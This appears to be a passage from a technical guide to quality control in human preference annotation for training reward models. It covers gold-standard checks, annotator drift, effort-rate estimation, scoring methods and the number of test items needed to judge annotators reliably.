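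Hidden checks take up paid time. Ziegler and colleagues did not train on the answers to quality-control questions, and they threw away the work of poor annotators, so their published label counts understate the human labour the project used. They say this overhead can easily exceed the useful work in a short training run, but was modest in their longer ones. A vendor can spread the cost over several projects by tracking which annotators do consistently good work.

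A fixed schedule is simpler to run. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting how people annotated a dataset, includes an example in which annotators judged how offensive tweets were. Every batch of 40 questions contained one attention check, two repeated questions and two tweets that the researchers had already labelled, one as inoffensive and one as highly offensive. These checks took up an eighth of the work, but only the two labelled tweets had gold answers. Two answers give very little information about a batch, so the researchers pooled all five checks and discarded any batch with at least two failures. This removed 12% of their data.

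Annotators can learn to recognise the items in a small gold set, so a developer who relies on hidden checks needs a steady supply of new ones.

### Shared items and researcher calibration

In their project, Stiennon and colleagues stayed in close contact with the annotators instead of leaving quality to a vendor's hidden benchmark. After preparing the task themselves, they worked in four steps:

1. New annotators completed the paid training, with its explained answers.
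2. Annotators then judged large batches of summaries on a website that the team had built. Before seeing the original post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This brought out ambiguities that people tend to miss once they know the post. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, which recorded how confident they were that one was better.
3. Each annotator got about 10% to 20% of their questions from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure agreement between annotators, and showed people the cases where they had disagreed.
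4. From time to time, the researchers did the task themselves and measured how often each annotator agreed with them.

Items in the shared pool have no fixed answer when annotators first judge them, but if a researcher later judges the same pair, that judgement can serve as a gold answer. Unlike a benchmark built in advance, these items come from current work, so they are never out of date, and an annotator can't know which ones a researcher will judge. But this method takes up researchers' time, and mistakes are found only after the annotator has judged many more comparisons.

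Stiennon and colleagues also used the calibration to interpret annotators' confidence. For each annotator, they looked for the confidence level above which that person's choices would match the researchers' 80% of the time on average. This might be "probably better" for a cautious annotator and "almost certainly better" for a bolder one. To test which of several reward models was best, they used only the comparisons above each annotator's threshold.

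Annotators also asked questions and discussed hard comparisons with each other in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls. Conversation can correct a misunderstanding that a gold score only detects. It can also spread shortcuts, so the researchers' own calibration was an important safeguard.

### Visible gold with immediate feedback

Annotators learn nothing from a hidden gold comparison because nobody tells them whether they got it right. The alternative is visible gold, where the annotator answers and then sees the correct answer. Hagendorff and Fabi recommend occasionally inserting summaries that experts have already rated into production work and giving annotators feedback on each one.

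The largest test of visible gold among the work covered here involved labeling faces rather than judging preferences. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues ran a series of experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in which annotators drew a box around every face in a photograph. The researchers used 140 photographs, ten for each number of faces from one to 14. They scored each box by the area it shared with the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two covered. A missed face scored zero.

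After each gold photograph, annotators saw the correct boxes next to their own, along with the number of faces they had missed and the accuracy of each box. The researchers tried several schedules. One put all the gold photographs at the start, and another mixed in one for every four ordinary photographs. A third followed the Fibonacci sequence, with gold at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on up to 50, then one for every 19 ordinary photographs. Over 100 photographs, the one-in-five schedule uses about 20 gold items and the Fibonacci schedule about 11.

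| Condition | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No visible gold | 73.7 |
| All gold at the start | 75.5 |
| One gold for every four ordinary photographs | 75.5 |
| The same, with a bonus for good work instead of a warning | 74.7 |
| Fibonacci schedule, then one for every 19 | 75.7 |
| Fibonacci schedule with extra tests, bonuses, blocking and a running score | 79.3 |

Average accuracy hardly differed between the schedules. But accuracy fell as annotators worked through more photographs if they had no visible gold or had seen it all at the start, and stayed steady if gold kept appearing. This supports testing newcomers often and everyone else occasionally. Scale had made a similar choice for hidden items.

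The first gain, of about two points, is uncertain. Hettiachchi and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but the condition without gold had only 24 annotators, who could do as many photographs as they liked, so a few careful or careless people could have moved the average by that much. They also noticed that many annotators left the visible-gold conditions after a few photographs, and took it as a good sign that some people quit when they met quality checks. These departures may well improve the data, but part of the gain could then come from who stayed rather than from what they learned.

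The step from 75.7 to 79.3 is larger but harder to interpret, because the researchers changed several things at once. Annotators who failed a gold photograph got another one immediately, and three failures in a row could get them blocked if their overall average was also too low. They could earn bonuses at two levels of accuracy, and a banner at the top of the screen showed their current score. The experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effects of bonuses and of blocking annotators.

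Feedback also works much better for boxes than for preferences. An annotator who sees a missed face knows what went wrong and will look harder next time. Someone who chose answer B and then learns that the experts chose A may not know why. A short explanation, such as "B gives the wrong day for the meeting", is enough when the comparison is clear-cut, but when it is close, the annotator learns only what the experts happen to prefer. Annotators can also pick up a misleading pattern from the feedback, as Le and colleagues found when most of their gold answers fell into one category. Once an annotator has seen the answer to a gold comparison, that comparison can no longer serve as a hidden test for them.

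A developer can get most of the benefit by using visible gold comparisons to teach annotators and different, hidden ones to measure them. If an annotator improves on the visible items but not on the hidden ones, the feedback has probably taught them the answers or a narrow trick rather than the task.

### How a gold set ages

Hidden gold comparisons have to resemble ordinary ones, but training changes the ordinary ones. Scale's benchmark items came from the original model, while Ziegler and colleagues kept training that model on the incoming judgements and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. They report that benchmark items and real items became distinguishable as training went on.

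The old items also stopped testing the right skill. The original model wrote natural-sounding summaries that were often false, while the trained one mostly copied sentences from the source. Annotators would mainly have had to spot false statements in fluent prose on the benchmark items, but decide which copied sentences covered the article best in the later work. An annotator who rewarded copying could have kept a good benchmark score, since few benchmark summaries would have exposed this mistake. The benchmark would therefore have been poorly suited to revealing the copying problem, though Ziegler and colleagues do not blame it for their late discovery.

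Later developers changed their models repeatedly too. Meta collected the preference data for *Llama 2* in 14 weekly batches, and the share of close comparisons rose sharply from batch to batch because the improving model's paired answers were harder to tell apart. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta collected new preference annotations in each of six rounds and made the prompts more complex as the model improved. A gold set from the first round can therefore overstate how well annotators judge later comparisons. A careful annotator might still match 95% of the old gold answers but agree with experts on only 65% of the current comparisons.

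*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated retraining of a conversational model already in public use, illustrates how fast preference work can change. Its researchers tested reward models on batches of comparisons collected after the models were trained. The reward models predicted about 55% to 60% of people's choices on one kind of chat data and only 50% to 55% on data from interactive conversations, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose substantially once the researchers added the new batch to the training data, so noise in the choices alone does not explain the low figures. The later batches must have contained some patterns that the models could not learn from the earlier ones, and a gold set drawn from the earlier batches would have missed them too.

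The remedy is to draw new gold comparisons from each new batch and retire old ones, with experts deciding the answers as before. The number of comparisons needed depends on how much of the set the developer replaces. With 14 weekly batches and a gold set of 50, replacing everything each week would take 700 gold comparisons. Replacing ten a week would take 180, counting the original 50 and ten for each of the 13 later batches.

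Gradual replacement also keeps the scores comparable. If a developer swaps the whole set and the average gold score drops from 94% to 88%, the developer can't tell whether the annotators have become less careful or the new items are harder. If some old items are still in use and scores on those have held steady, the new items are probably harder, or some of their gold answers are wrong.

Finding replacements gets harder as the model improves. If half the pairs in an early batch are clear-cut, experts need to read about 20 to find ten usable ones. If only a tenth are clear-cut in a later batch, they need to read about 100. A reward model can reduce the reading by picking out likely candidates, but it has to be recent, for the reason *CharacterFlywheel* illustrates. The developer will also be tempted to keep the old items, since clear-cut pairs are much easier to find among them, but the gold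 set will then stop resembling the pairs annotators currently compare.

### When the annotators change

Annotators' standards also sometimes change even when the work stays the same, which Stiennon and colleagues call "labeler drift". The criteria people apply can gradually shift as new annotators join and experienced ones do more of the task. The researchers might then find that annotators agree with them less, or that a model seems to improve when only the annotators have changed.

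To guard against this, they included the same kind of comparison in most batches. Each paired a summary from their supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, with the Reddit poster's own summary. They recorded how often annotators preferred the baseline. The new judgements did not affect either source, so a change in this rate would suggest a change in the annotators. The rate stayed roughly constant, within chance variation.

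This check needs no gold answers. If annotators prefer the baseline 40% of the time in March and 55% in June, something has changed, whichever figure is right. But the check needs many comparisons. With 200 in each batch, chance alone will typically move the rate by about five points from one batch to the next, so a real shift of three or four points would go unnoticed. The rate is also an average, so it may not move at all if half the annotators become stricter about length while the other half become more lenient. And it covers only the qualities on which the two sources differ. If neither the baseline nor the Reddit authors copy whole sentences, a growing preference for copied sentences will not show up.

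Annotators' standards can shift a lot when they score answers instead of choosing between them. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but these drifted during training as annotators got used to the changing model's output. More recent evidence comes from Arena, a website where members of the public compare answers from two AI models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) compares votes on the same pairs of models at different times between May 2023 and August 2024. The models in each pair did not change, but the share of votes saying that both answers were bad rose steadily. Across all votes, that share was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, even though the models on the site had become far stronger.

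Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, so harder questions could account for some of this. Still, the result fits Ziegler and colleagues' observation that people judge an answer partly by what they have come to expect. Preference comparisons offer some protection, because a person who becomes harder to please may mark both answers down and still prefer the same one. They offer less protection if the new expectations favour one answer's style.

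Fatigue can look like drift. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) follows three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row in the training batch and 1.7 to 1.9 times in the sixth and seventh batches. The trend was clear for two of the three, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign that the annotators were labelling without paying much attention, although runs also get longer if the later texts lean more towards one sentiment. A developer collecting preferences can rule out uneven material as the cause by randomising which answer comes first. An annotator who reads carefully will then choose the same side about twice in a row on average, so much longer runs are suspicious.

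Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, formalizes the drift check for AI judges, which can also change without warning when their supplier updates them. The method uses a fixed set of human-labeled items, which Li calls anchors. The current judge scores an anchor at regular intervals, and the monitor tracks the gap between its score and the human label. Since the anchors and their labels never change, only a change in the judge can shift the typical gap. In one test, after a switch to a newer version of the same AI model, the monitor correctly identified the judge as the source of the drift in all 60 runs.

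The more often annotation teams run an ordinary significance test, the more likely they are to get a false alarm. Li found that the common procedure of repeating such a test after every new result raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. The problem is milder with weekly checks, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied separately to 14 weekly batches, still has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm.

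Li's alternative resembles a series of bets that the judge has changed. The monitor starts with one notional unit of money and bets on each new gap. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. Watching for both harsher and more lenient judging takes two sets of bets, so the threshold doubles to 40.

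Anchors work less well with people, because an annotator who sees the same comparison every few weeks may remember it and repeat the earlier answer, which would hide any drift. Stiennon and colleagues' check largely avoids this because annotators can judge new posts and summaries each time, even though the two sources of summaries stay the same.

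## Turning gold answers into a score

An annotator who matches 43 out of 50 gold answers has a plain gold score of 86%. As with agreement between experts, this score should be compared with the guessing level, which is 50% for two options and 25% for four. A score of 80% is 60% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement with two options, and 73% of the way with four. If annotators rank several answers, the developer can break each ranking into pairs, which makes the guessing level 50%.

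Even careful people score below 100%, because they sometimes disagree with a gold answer. To interpret an annotator's score, a developer needs to know what careful people would get.

### The effort model

The formula that helps a developer choose gold comparisons can also score annotators. It follows from a model that Liu, Wang and colleagues use, in which the annotator flips a coin whenever they don't judge with care. With η and p as before, the chance of a match is the sum of a part due to care and a part due to luck:

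P(match) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

| Type of comparison | Full effort (η = 1) | Guessing on a fifth (η = 0.8) | Guessing on everything (η = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut (p = 95%) | 95% | 86% | 50% |
| Close (p = 65%) | 65% | 62% | 50% |

An annotator who starts guessing on a fifth of the work loses nine points on clear-cut comparisons but only three on close ones.

For simplicity, Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that η is the same for every comparison. But people may read short answers and skip long ones, in which case a gold set of mostly short answers would overstate their effort.

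The coin flip is a simplification too. It fits an annotator who always clicks the first answer, if the order of answers is random, but not one who always picks the longer answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) replaces the coin flip with each annotator's own habit, estimated from the data.

Liu, Cai and colleagues also describe a version in which effort affects every comparison. Effort multiplies the gap between the two answers' reward scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a half-hearted annotator sees every difference less sharply. At an effort of 0.8, this version predicts a 91% match on the clear-cut comparison and 62% on the close one. The two versions differ most on the most obvious comparisons. If 99.9% of careful people would give the gold answer, the coin-flip version predicts 90% at the same effort, and this one predicts 99.6%. An annotator who misses a tenth of the most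 obvious gold comparisons is therefore probably skipping some comparisons rather than reading all of them a little too fast.

Some evidence suggests that the coin-flip version is useful. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, used it in a method for ranking AI models from people's choices. In one dataset, 112 people compared images from 28 compression models. The researchers repeatedly resampled the annotators and checked whether each method still ranked the official leaderboard's top model first. Their method did so 99% of the time, compared with 75% for a method that treated everyone as equally reliable. Among the 50 people who had passed a check of their eyesight and screens, both methods succeeded about 99% of the time. Estimating effort therefore seems to help mainly when some annotators are unreliable.

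### When the expert could have chosen differently

So far, the gold answer has been fixed and only the annotator's choice has varied. But when a single expert sets the gold answers, that expert might have chosen differently on another day, and a different expert might have disagreed. Liu, Wang and colleagues allow for this. For each comparison, let p be the chance that a careful annotator prefers answer A, and pₑ the chance that the expert does. Then define:

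c = 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2)

If c̄ is the average of c over all the comparisons, the chance of a match is:

P(match) = (1 + c̄η)/2

c̄ measures how strongly careful annotators and the expert lean the same way. It is 1 if they always make the same choice. A comparison adds nothing to c̄ if either the annotators or the expert are evenly split, and reduces it if they lean in opposite directions.

If the expert is certain to choose A, pₑ is 1 and c is 2p − 1. For a clear-cut comparison where p is 95%, c is 0.9, and an annotator with an effort rate of 0.8 matches the expert 86% of the time, as in the simpler formula. If the expert also chooses A only 95% of the time, c falls to 0.81 and the match rate to 82%. The drop in c is much larger on close comparisons. When both the expert and careful annotators choose A 65% of the time, c is just 0.09, and a fully careful annotator would match the expert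 54.5% of the time, barely more often than someone guessing.

A developer can estimate c̄ without knowing how often the expert would waver, by having several people it trusts to work carefully judge the gold set without seeing the answers. Their effort rate is close to 1, so their match rate should be close to (1 + c̄)/2. If they match 90% of the gold answers, c̄ is about 0.8.

### Working back to the effort rate

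Once the developer has c̄, it can turn the formula around:

η = (2 × gold score − 1) / c̄

With a gold score of 86% and a c̄ of 0.9, this gives 0.72/0.9, or an effort rate of 80%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed value of p. The table shows what a developer would conclude from an annotator's score of 86% under three assumptions about p.

| Assumed match rate of careful people (p) | Estimated effort rate |
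|---|---|
| 95% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 86% | 100% |

If careful people match 86% of the gold answers and the developer assumes 95%, the developer will conclude that a fully careful annotator guessed on a fifth of the work. Assuming 86% when the true rate is 95% makes someone who does guess on a fifth of the work appear fully careful. The worst errors happen when the developer mistakes close comparisons for clear-cut ones. A careful annotator will match only 65% of the gold answers on a set of close comparisons, and a developer who assumes 95% will estimate that person's effort at 33%.

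An annotator who scores 98% when p is assumed to be 95% has an estimated effort rate of 107%, which is impossible. One such result may be luck, but if many annotators have estimates above 100%, the developer has probably set p too low.

The formula also magnifies chance variation in the gold score. A one-point change in the gold score moves the estimated effort rate by 2.2 points when p is 95%, but by 6.7 points when p is 65%, so a gold set of close comparisons has to be much larger to give an equally precise estimate.

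### Ties and stated confidence

Some interfaces let annotators call a comparison a tie, and the developer has to decide how to count these answers. Suppose an annotator judges 20 gold comparisons, gets 12 right and 2 wrong, and calls the other 6 ties. Leaving out the ties gives a score of 12 out of 14, or 86%. Counting them as wrong gives 60%, and counting each as half right gives 75%.

Leaving out ties, as OpenAI's summarisation team did, is sensible for ordinary comparisons, many of which are close. But when the gold answers are clear-cut, it rewards annotators for avoiding decisions, since they could call a tie whenever they were unsure. Counting a tie as half a match is fairer, because guessing by coin flip would score the same on average.

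Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026) treat ties as information in *E³mo-Bench*, where people compared the emotions in pairs of videos. Their model adds a margin δ to the Bradley-Terry formula, so an option wins only if it appears better by more than δ. With δ = 0.5, two equally good options tie about 24% of the time, but the rate drops to about 5% when one leads by three points. An annotator who calls a quarter of the clear-cut gold comparisons ties is therefore behaving as if the options were equally good.

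Stated confidence can also help. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people said whether one response was much better, slightly better or about the same. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. The sample is small, so the 68% figure is rough, but these results are a reason not to treat weak and strong preferences as equally good evidence.

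People also use confidence scales differently, so the OpenAI team set a separate threshold for each annotator, aiming for 80% average agreement. Suppose an annotator makes 50 choices at each of four confidence levels, and these match the researchers' choices 58%, 70%, 82% and 93% of the time, from least to most confident. The overall match rate is 76%, but excluding the least confident level raises it to 82%, so the threshold falls just below the second level. Choices at that level are kept even though only 70% of them match, because the target applies to the average.

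Confidence thresholds would work badly as a filter on gold scores, because annotators could protect their scores by never reporting high confidence. It is safer to score every answer and look at confidence separately. For example, an annotator who is confident about most of the gold comparisons they get wrong may have misunderstood the instructions.

### Weighting by difficulty

A plain score gives every gold comparison the same weight. Liu, Cai and colleagues instead use a maximum-likelihood estimate, the effort rate that makes the annotator's actual answers most probable. If the developer knows p for each comparison, this method gives more weight to the clear-cut ones.

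An annotator who guesses on everything misses a clear-cut comparison 50% of the time, while a fully careful annotator misses it 5% of the time, so a miss is ten times as likely from the guesser. On a close comparison the rates are 50% and 35%, so a miss is only about 1.4 times as likely.

Suppose two annotators each judge ten clear-cut and ten close comparisons, and each matches 15 of the 20 gold answers, for a plain score of 75%. One misses five close comparisons, and a careful person is about 380 times as likely as a guesser to produce that record. The other misses five clear-cut comparisons, a record that a guesser is about 290 times as likely to produce as a careful person.

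Item response theory, which exam designers use, goes further by allowing careful people to differ in skill. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes its main ingredients: the person's ability θ, the item's difficulty b, and its discrimination a, which sets how sharply the item separates strong from weak candidates. Extended versions add a lower limit for lucky guesses and an upper limit for slips by able people. For a two-way comparison with no slips, the formula is:

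P(match) = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An annotator whose ability equals the item's difficulty will match the gold answer 75% of the time. If a is 1 and the annotator's ability is two points above the difficulty, the chance is 94%.

These weights depend on accurate estimates of difficulty. A developer who estimates difficulty from how often the whole workforce misses a comparison may mistake widespread carelessness for difficulty, and so penalize it too little. Basing the estimates only on people known to be careful avoids this, but a small group can't measure the difficulty of each comparison precisely. Sorting the gold set into two or three bands of difficulty is probably more reliable than giving each comparison its own weight.

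### Scoring by topic

One overall score can hide a weakness in one kind of work. Suppose half the gold comparisons concern everyday advice and half concern computer code. An annotator who matches 95% of the advice answers and 59% of the code answers scores 77% overall. If code makes up 80% of the annotator's actual work, the score should weight each topic by its share of that work, which gives 66%.

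Separate scores are less reliable because each is based on fewer answers. An annotator with only five gold comparisons on code drops to 60% by missing two.

### Shrinking towards the workforce average

Statisticians deal with small samples by pulling each score towards the average for the group, which they call shrinkage. Suppose the workforce usually matches 80% of the gold answers, and a new annotator matches 13 out of 20, or 65%. The developer adds 20 imaginary earlier answers, of which 16 were right and four wrong:

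(13 + 16) / (20 + 20) = 72.5%

*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) also explains the prior, or starting assumption, as a record of imaginary earlier items, some of which the annotator judged wrongly. These imaginary answers affect the score less as real ones accumulate. If the annotator then matches 65 out of 100 gold answers, the adjusted score is 67.5%.

Shrinkage can also change the order of annotators. A newcomer with 20 out of 20 correct drops from 100% to 90%, while a veteran with 190 out of 200 drops only from 95% to nearly 94%. The veteran now ranks higher, which makes sense because 20 correct answers out of 20 are weaker evidence than 190 out of 200. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) gives a similar reason for shrinking reliability estimates when data are scarce. Without shrinkage, the estimates can be badly wrong, and a method that relies on them may do worse than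 a simple majority vote.

The number of imaginary answers should reflect how much annotators differ. Using 20 of them, with an average of 80%, assumes that about two-thirds of annotators have true match rates within nine points of that average. If some annotators are experts and others click at random, the real spread is wider, and this assumption will make the random clickers look better than they are. A developer with enough past scores can estimate the real spread and use it to set the number.

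Shrinkage can change the estimate a great deal. Aczel and colleagues apply it to the effort rate itself, with a prior that acts like nine careful judgements and one guess. For an annotator who matches 13 out of 20 clear-cut gold answers, the plain formula gives an effort rate of 33%, while their prior raises it to about 70%. They chose the prior for ranking models, where the main danger is overreacting to a few odd answers. A developer deciding whether to keep an annotator would have to ask whether its own annotators are that careful.

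### Three causes of a low score

Even a well-estimated score can't show why an annotator disagrees with the gold answers. Suppose careful, skilled people who share the experts' standard match 95% of a gold set. Three other annotators could each score 77% for a different reason.

| Annotator | What goes wrong | Where the misses fall |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Guesses on 40% of the comparisons | Everywhere: 77% on all kinds |
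| Lacks skill | Reads everything but can't judge code, which is half the gold set | 95% on everyday advice, 59% on code |
| Different standard | Prefers brief answers where the experts prefer thorough ones, on a fifth of the gold set | 95% where the standards agree, 5% where they conflict |

The effort formula gives all three annotators an effort rate of 60%, but this is correct only for the careless one, because the other two read every comparison.

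The pattern of an annotator's misses is more informative than the total. Guessing and ignorance pull a score towards 50%, so a score far below 50% on one kind of comparison needs another explanation. Aczel and colleagues found some unscreened annotators who agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. Many guessers would fall slightly below half by chance, so only very low scores suggest something other than guessing. *am-ELO* (2025) lets an annotator's estimated ability go below zero, which means that they tend to favour the weaker model, and flags such annotators as anomalous. But a negative ability could come from misreading the scale, relying on a misleading shortcut or sincerely valuing something else.

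In Ghafouri and colleagues' example of a different standard, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer carefully and consistently, so checking whether they repeat their own choices will not reveal the difference.

Ivey and colleagues used a simulation to test how much this problem distorts estimates of reliability. They created 150 artificial annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that held different opinions on some items, and gave each annotator their own rate of careless answers. Estimates from a standard method that assumes one right answer per item had a correlation of 0.58 with the annotators' true reliability. The correlation was 0.81 for NUTMEG, which allows each group its own right answer. The simulation favoured NUTMEG, because the artificial annotators behaved much as the model assumes and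 the researchers supplied each annotator's group, which a developer often won't know.

The right remedy for a low score depends on its cause. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They recommend feedback, retraining or filtering for annotators who fail to follow the instructions, but clearer instructions or better-defined categories when the answers depend on personal values. Their interviewees mostly attributed errors to honest mistakes, caused by tiredness or by shortcuts such as judging a text's sentiment from keywords. A developer can start by asking the annotator to explain a few of the misses. If the annotator says they prefer brief answers, for example, the developer can check whether the instructions asked for thorough ones.

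## How many gold comparisons it takes to judge one annotator and a whole workforce

Ma and colleagues admitted candidates to their image-preference project if they matched the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs. A candidate who matches 80% of the answers in the long run will average 16, but could easily score 14 or 18 on a single test by luck. The table shows how often candidates of different ability would pass this test, a stricter test of the same length, and a longer one.

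| Candidate's true match rate | Passes at 16 of 20 | Passes at 18 of 20 | Passes at 85 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 68% | 96% |
| 80% | 63% | 21% | 13% |
| 70% | 24% | 4% | under 0.1% |

Raising the pass mark to 18 excludes most of the weaker candidates, but also about a third of the good ones. Passing fewer weak candidates while also rejecting fewer good ones requires a longer test.

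Twenty items are enough to stop people who guess on everything, since they get 16 or more right only 0.6% of the time. Ma and colleagues could also accept some weak annotators, because 9 to 19 people judged each pair and the researchers trained their model only on pairs with very high agreement. A developer who gives each comparison to a single annotator, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, can't filter out errors this way.

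### Telling full effort from four-fifths effort

During production, a developer wants to catch people who read most comparisons and guess on the rest. Under the effort model, a fully careful annotator matches 95% of clear-cut gold answers, while one who guesses on a fifth of them matches 86%. Suppose the developer wants to fail the careful annotator no more than 5% of the time, and to pass the careless one no more than 5% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, the number of gold comparisons needed is roughly:

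n = [1.645 × (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₀(1 − p₀))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₁ is the careful annotator's match rate and p₀ is the careless one's. The number 1.645 is used because 5% of scores lie more than that many standard deviations to one side of the average. With match rates of 95% and 86%, n is 107 gold comparisons.

On close comparisons, where the two annotators match 65% and 62% of the gold answers, n is about 2,800. The gap is a third as wide, and because the formula squares it, this alone multiplies n by nine. Scores near 60% also vary more by chance than scores near 90%, which almost triples n again.

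| Careless annotator's effort rate | Clear-cut gold comparisons needed | Close gold comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 350 | about 11,000 |
| 80% | 107 | about 2,800 |
| 50% | about 25 | about 450 |
| 0% (guesses on everything) | about 10 | about 115 |

If the items are clear-cut, the few tens to a hundred gold comparisons that Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend are therefore enough to catch an annotator who guesses on half the work, and almost enough to catch one who guesses on a fifth.

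With 107 items, a suitable pass mark is 98. By exact calculation, a fully careful annotator then fails 4% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items passes 6% of the time. An annotator who guesses on only a tenth of the items passes 43% of the time. To reliably tell that annotator from a fully careful one, a developer needs the 350 items in the table.

The pass mark also depends on the assumption that careful annotators match 95% of the gold answers. If they match only 90%, because some gold comparisons are closer than the developer thought, 64% of careful annotators will score below 98.

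### A limit that no test can beat

A cleverer test might seem to need fewer items. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much cleverness can help. Their Proposition 3.1 concerns a developer who inspects n of an annotator's labels to decide whether the person's effort rate is at most η₀, a level that deserves a penalty, or at least η₁, the target. The developer can make two mistakes: passing someone at the penalty level and failing someone at the target level. However the developer uses the labels, the chances of these two mistakes satisfy:

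P(pass a careless annotator) + P(fail a careful one) ≥ ½ × exp(−nD)

D measures how differently the two kinds of annotator behave on a typical comparison. If q₀ and q₁ are the chances that each of them picks a given answer, D is the average over all comparisons of:

q₀ ln(q₀/q₁) + (1 − q₀) ln((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))

Evenly split comparisons add nothing to D. With effort rates of 80% and 100%, D is 0.059 on clear-cut comparisons, and any test with total error below 10% needs at least 28 items. On close comparisons, D is 0.002 and the minimum is 824 items. The threshold test needs 107 items on clear-cut comparisons and 2,800 on close ones, which is three to four times the minimum. The proposition's minimum is favorable to the developer because it allows for tests that use the exact split careful people would produce on every comparison.

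Liu, Wang and colleagues then computed the limit for four preference datasets. Most of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback are close, so it takes 100 to 500 inspected labels per annotator to reduce the total error to what they call a reasonable level. Skywork requires far fewer.

These figures depend on estimates of how careful people would split, and each estimate has a weakness. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers adjusted a reward model's predictions to fit the recorded choices. Any careless choices among them make people look more divided than they are and so inflate the number of labels needed. UltraFeedback's probabilities come from scores given by GPT-4, and HelpSteer's from human ratings averaged over five qualities. The reward model for Skywork came from the same project as the dataset and had probably trained on these pairs, which would make them look clearer than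 they are. The estimate of 100 to 500 is therefore rough, and because it comes from a lower limit, a practical test could need several times more.

The datasets represent ordinary work, and the calculation applies when an expert checks a random sample of that work. If a developer instead selects clear-cut gold comparisons, about a hundred per annotator are enough, but the result measures how careful the annotator is rather than how well they judge close comparisons.

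### Five weeks for one verdict

Suppose an annotator judges 1,000 comparisons a week, the figure Liu, Wang and colleagues use as an example, and 2% of them are gold. At 20 gold comparisons a week, collecting 107 takes more than five weeks. By then, an annotator who guesses on a fifth of comparisons has guessed on about 1,000 ordinary ones, which may already be in the training data. Collecting 2,800 close gold comparisons would take nearly three years.

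Many projects use much more gold. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, report that people who post tasks online typically make 10% to 30% of the questions gold. The crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower recommended 20%. At that rate the same annotator would answer 107 gold comparisons in about half a week, but the developer would be paying for 200 answers a week that add nothing to the training data.

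Projects also differ widely in how many gold questions they use and what accuracy they require, even for similar work. Bragg and colleagues compare three research teams that hired annotators to label relations between things mentioned in a text. The teams made 13%, 20% and 30% of their questions gold, and set their accuracy thresholds at 67%, 80% and 85%. None of them described how it chose these numbers.

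### False alarms among ten thousand annotators

A test with a 5% chance of misjudging each annotator makes many mistakes across a large workforce. Suppose a company has 10,000 annotators, of whom 500 guess on a fifth of the work and 9,500 are fully careful. A test with 5% error each way flags 475 of the careless annotators and misses 25. It also wrongly flags 475 of the careful ones, so half of the people it flags have done nothing wrong.

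The proportion depends heavily on how common carelessness is. The last column of the table shows what happens if everyone on the list takes a second test of the same length with new items, and the company acts only on those who fail both tests.

| Careless share of the workforce | Careless people flagged | Careful people flagged | Share of flagged people who are careless | Share after another test |
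|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 78% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% | 99% |

The extra test adds little work because few people take it. In the example with 5% careless annotators, 950 people take it, which increases total testing by about a tenth. It clears all but 24 of the 475 careful people, but it also clears about 24 of the careless ones, so roughly 10% of careless annotators now go undetected instead of 5%.

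Another way to reduce false alarms is to give everyone a longer test with a more lenient pass mark. About 160 items would cut the false-alarm rate to around 0.5% while still catching about 95% of the careless annotators. The list would then contain around 50 careful people, but the company would need 50% more gold answers from everybody.

As with drift checks, repeated testing produces more false alarms. If the company runs the 5% test ten times a year, about 40% of its fully careful annotators, some 3,800 people, will fail at least once. Penalising annotators for a single failure would eventually punish most of a careful workforce.

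These numbers assume that careful people fail only through bad luck, independently of one another. A wrong gold answer breaks that assumption because nearly every careful annotator will be marked wrong on it. One wrong answer among the 107 raises the failure rate of careful annotators from 4% to 8%. Five wrong answers raise it to 54%, and the company would flag about 5,100 careful people. Retesting doesn't help them if the new items come from the same experts and contain as many errors. So if far more people fail than chance would produce, the company should check the gold set before it questions the annotators.

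### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A fixed test of 107 items wastes effort on annotators whose record is clear after 30. A sequential test checks the evidence after every answer and stops as soon as that evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s.

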